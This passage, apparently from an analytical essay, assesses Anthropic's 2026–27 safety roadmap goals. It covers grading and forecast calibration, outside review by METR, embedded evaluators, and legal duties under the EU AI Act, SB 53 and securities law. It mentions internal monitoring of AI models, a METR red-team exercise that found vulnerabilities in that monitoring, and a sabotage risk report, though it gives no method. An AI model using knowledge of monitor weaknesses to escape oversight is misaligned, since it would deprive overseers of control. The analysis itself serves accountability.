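| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Move towards "eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
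| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened on 19 October |

Anthropic had closed seven goals, including the one on red-teaming. A lenient grader would pass six and fail only the one on the Constitution. A strict grader, who wanted the whole result by the original date, would pass four, also failing the secure environment and the policy roadmap, which Anthropic reported as complete a week late.

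Anthropic delayed the secure environment so that the same staff could work on basic security improvements, which may well have been sensible. It has said it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders have trouble telling whether the company changed a goal for that reason or because its priorities really changed, since the explanation comes from the company in both cases.

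The project also involved a forecast that seems to have been wrong. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". Either progress was much faster than it expected, or the October plan is much narrower than what it had doubted was feasible.

The goal on the Constitution shows why it helps to state confidence for each part. Anthropic had moderate confidence in the parts that used interpretability and high confidence in most of the rest. It later admitted falling short in challenging its own alignment arguments, a part it had been highly confident about. In July it had also given itself more time to publish revisions of the Constitution, in a change it called a clarification. The 90-day limit would start when it deployed a model trained on the new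 text instead of when it updated the text internally.

Some goals are almost impossible to miss. After the report on customer data, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one, and it announced that it would not. By 15 January it will publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it hasn't. Such goals force a decision by a set date, but they shouldn't count for much in a score.

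A target date can also be too late for the goal to serve its purpose. In its roadmap, Anthropic says AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to have met most of its goals by then. It declared its AI research threshold met in November, but the goals for monitoring and attack investigations are not due until January. Anthropic could therefore meet both goals on time and still be later than it had intended. The monitoring goal is also easier to meet than the measure in the policy, because the goal is to move "toward" the "eyes on everything" state, while the policy calls for achieving it.

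### Ten goals at 70%

Suppose Anthropic replaced "moderate confidence" with a number and gave each of ten goals a 70% chance. If the goals were independent and the forecasts accurate, Anthropic could expect to meet about seven. Meeting five to nine would be unremarkable, since that range has a 92% probability. The probability of meeting all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

Meeting all ten goals would suggest that a company had set them too low, though the company would probably celebrate. Ten independent goals would all be met about 60% of the time if each had a 95% chance, compared with about 3% if each had a 70% chance. Lenient grading could also produce a perfect score, so an outsider would need to look at the tests as well as the total.

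Goals within one company aren't really independent, because a security incident or a shortage of engineers can delay several at once. In the extreme case, if all ten succeed or fail together, a perfect score has a 70% probability and is weak evidence for any conclusion.

A company's results should therefore get two grades, one for meeting targets and one for forecasting. A company that gives ten goals a 40% chance each and meets four has missed most of its targets but forecast well. Using both grades would let a company set hard goals without pretending to be confident of meeting them, though it would have to explain its misses to people who read only the first grade.

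Anthropic's seven closed goals are too few to test even a numerical forecast. If Anthropic had given each goal a 70% chance of success, there would have been a 35% chance of four or fewer successes and a 33% chance of six or more. Both the strict and lenient scores would therefore have been consistent with the forecast.

### Who can check the grades?

Anthropic's staff are in the best position to notice if the company grades itself too generously. All full-time employees can see the unredacted roadmap and can anonymously report possible violations of the policy. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It also hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this review doesn't cover how well the safeguards work.

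The policy doesn't require outsiders to grade the goals. It requires outside review only of some Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must also discuss any goals it missed. Review is required when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that an outside reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) decides whether a report is that heavily redacted.

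In a compulsory review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They can't publish confidential information, but they can criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review and approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time.

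For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy. When Anthropic revised the report during the review, METR reviewed both versions and described the differences in an appendix. METR did the same with the February Risk Report, but in its updated review it still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

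These reviews also take time. METR published its two reviews of the August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report came out, according to its *Updates* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. A review this late can correct the public record and influence the next decision, but it can't affect a release that has already happened.

### Evaluators inside the company

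In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR this access.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

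Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR's terms are therefore better than its supporters might have feared, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get such terms.

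Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors with such close ties might have to withdraw. Staffing should be easier to fix, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

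The embedded evaluators' lack of authority is harder to fix. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, such as the power to order a bank to hold more capital. METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Publication can still be effective. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated how much its research had accelerated. The finding was presumably unwelcome, but Anthropic did not block it. However, METR began receiving the data for that work a month before Amodei's pledge. The finding is good evidence for giving evaluators access, but it doesn't show how much it helps to also give them desks and laptops inside the company.

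An embedded team could also grade a roadmap goal. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Repeating the exercise in January would test the "eyes on everything" goal better than Anthropic's own judgement would.

### What the law requires

Unlike voluntary reviews, laws carry penalties, but mostly for dishonesty and broken procedures, and rarely for missing a goal or making a bad forecast.

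The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must define tiers of risk based on what models can do, and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

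Companies give these estimates to the EU's AI Office, but the Code doesn't generally require them to publish the full document. The office could therefore build the long record of comparable forecasts that outsiders lack. A wrong estimate isn't in itself a violation, but a company that makes no estimate departs from the Code and must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate those duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving misleading answers to its requests for information.

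California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary promises binding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they set and assess their thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. By comparison, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

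The developer can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but it can't leave the promise on its website and ignore it.

SB 53 probably doesn't oblige Anthropic to meet its roadmap goals, because the company has a separate framework for its legal duties. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic avoided calling the goals commitments because of such laws. A law that penalises companies for breaking their promises does give them a reason to promise less.

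The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, including statements outside the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic's red-teaming system had lost most of its comparisons and the company had announced that the system won, Anthropic could have been liable even though the goal was not binding. Calling the goal complete on the basis of a somewhat narrower test is much easier to defend.

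In August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by "less than a factor of 2", when its private estimate was just below two. That statement comes closer to a violation. The attorney general would have to show that the difference between the statement and the estimate mattered, and Anthropic could reply that it believed its estimate was too high.

### Forecasts in a prospectus

A company faces stricter rules when it sells shares to the public. In the United States, a 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, for example if the company identifies them as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. Courts may still decide that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading. An older Securities and Exchange Commission rule also protects some forecasts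 made in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. But a forecast isn't false just because it turns out wrong. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact when events disprove it. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has not consulted a lawyer.

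By this standard, Anthropic would not be liable for saying that it expected the pace to double just because progress in 2027 turned out to be ordinary. But if its own forecasters had given the doubling a 20% chance, the prospectus would have misrepresented what the company believed. It would have been misleading from the day it appeared, even if the doubling later happened, though in that case investors could recover little unless they had lost money.

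The federal appeals court that covers California has ruled, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a risk warning can itself mislead investors if it presents the risk as hypothetical when it has already occurred. These rulings gave Anthropic a strong reason to admit, before it sold any shares, that the unnoticed acceleration it had warned of in its first prospectus had already happened.

Securities law protects investors who lose money. A person harmed by a model released without adequate safeguards would have to use other laws, such as those on negligence, under which it matters whether the harm was foreseeable. The company's own forecast could then be evidence against it. If it had predicted that its model would be able to break into networks by March, it would struggle to argue in April that the danger was unforeseeable. This gives a company reason to prepare for what it forecasts,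 but also to avoid putting forecasts in writing.
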